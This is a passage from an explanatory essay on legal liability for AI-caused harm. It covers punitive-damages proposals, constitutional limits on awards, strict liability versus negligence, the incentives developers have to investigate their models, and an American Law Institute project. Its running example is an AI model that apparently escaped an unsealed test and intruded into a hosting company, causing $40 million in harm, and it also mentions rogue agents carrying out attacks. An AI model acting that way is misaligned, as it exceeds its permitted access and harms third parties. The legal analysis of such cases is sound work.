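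The idea is clever because it uses a warning event that leaves the company and the courts intact. The intrusion into the hosting company might be such an event. But nobody knows the numbers needed to calculate the award. If one expert put the expected catastrophic harm at $10 million and another at $1 billion, the award could be $1 billion or $100 billion, respectively. A catastrophe may also happen without a smaller accident first, leaving the court no chance to make the award. And if the developer could pay only $5 billion, the threat of a $10 billion award would deter it no more than the threat of a $5 billion one. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, which would need a statute.

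Judges could not adopt the proposal by themselves under current law. Punitive damages normally require conduct much worse than carelessness. Anthropic's statement that a model behaved recklessly does not prove such conduct, because courts would ask what people at the company knew. The Constitution also limits the amount. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court struck down an award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. If the hosting company received $40 million in compensation, punitive damages of nine times that amount would be $360 million. At odds of 1 in 100, the developer would expect to pay $3.6 million in punitive damages for creating a $100 million risk. The Court has also barred juries from punishing a company directly for harm to people who are not part of the lawsuit,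 so it would be hard to include possible victims of a future blackout in the award. Courts are therefore very unlikely to impose Weil's full award without a change in constitutional law.

Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Companies pass the cost of liability insurance on to customers through higher prices, and customers may pay more for protection this way than they would for their own insurance. This objection is stronger for a customer whose agent orders too much flour than for the hosting company, which had bought nothing from the developer.

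### Should courts or regulators go first?

The best argument for leaving AI to the common law is that negligence already covers accidents no legislator has imagined. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that no statute protects software in general from tort claims. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts backed by the British government, expects English judges to adapt old rules to AI by analogy. Judges can also treat different harms differently. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) favor such a mixture of approaches but call it an open question whether tort law can apply them effectively to what looks like a single subject.

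Critics of this approach point out that a court sets the standard only after somebody is hurt. Fathom, an AI governance organization, adds that judges and juries are not experts, and that AI changes so quickly that a verdict may concern outdated methods. The objection is persuasive for technical questions, such as which tests a developer should have run on a new model. It is weaker for the hosting company's case, because jurors can decide whether someone should have checked that the test was sealed without understanding machine learning.

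Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best form of tort liability for AI, but he makes a more serious objection, that the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate their models' dangers or publish what they find. Anthropic found its fourth incident only because it kept looking, and it then searched about 481 million transcripts for more. Each discovery could help someone sue Anthropic. A company that never looked would have less to hand over, although a jury might hold its failure to investigate against it. Companies can also have their lawyers direct the research and then keep it private, as Workday did with its bias tests.

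Ramakrishnan concludes that tort law is partly "perverse" for governing advanced AI, and that government bodies or neutral experts urgently need the power to check how developers investigate risks. Judges cannot solve this by choosing a stricter standard of liability, which might give developers even more reason to stay silent. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) suggests starting with disclosure programs and legal protection for researchers. California and New York have already passed laws that require leading developers to adopt safety frameworks and report serious incidents. These laws can also help in court, because a developer that ignored its own published framework would struggle to argue that it had been careful.

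Tort law would still be necessary under regulation. A regulator could have required the developer to check its internet connection, but somebody would still have to decide who pays the $40 million. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that some senators from both parties want Congress to decide this by making developers and users liable for misuse, including attacks by rogue agents.

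### A guide for judges

The American Law Institute approved a project on civil liability for AI in October 2024. The institute says the project will draw on existing tort doctrines to produce principles that help courts, regulators and technologists assign responsibility for harm. The principles will not bind anyone, but a judge facing the first intrusion case would have a strong reason to read them, and judges in different states would have the same text to work from.

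Geistfeld, who leads the project, and Ramakrishnan, who also works on it, have both written about the drawbacks of strict liability, so the principles will probably start from negligence. This is a guess, and the institute's members may want something else. If the principles recommend a stricter rule for some kinds of testing, the institute's own history with airplanes is a good reason to specify when that rule should end.
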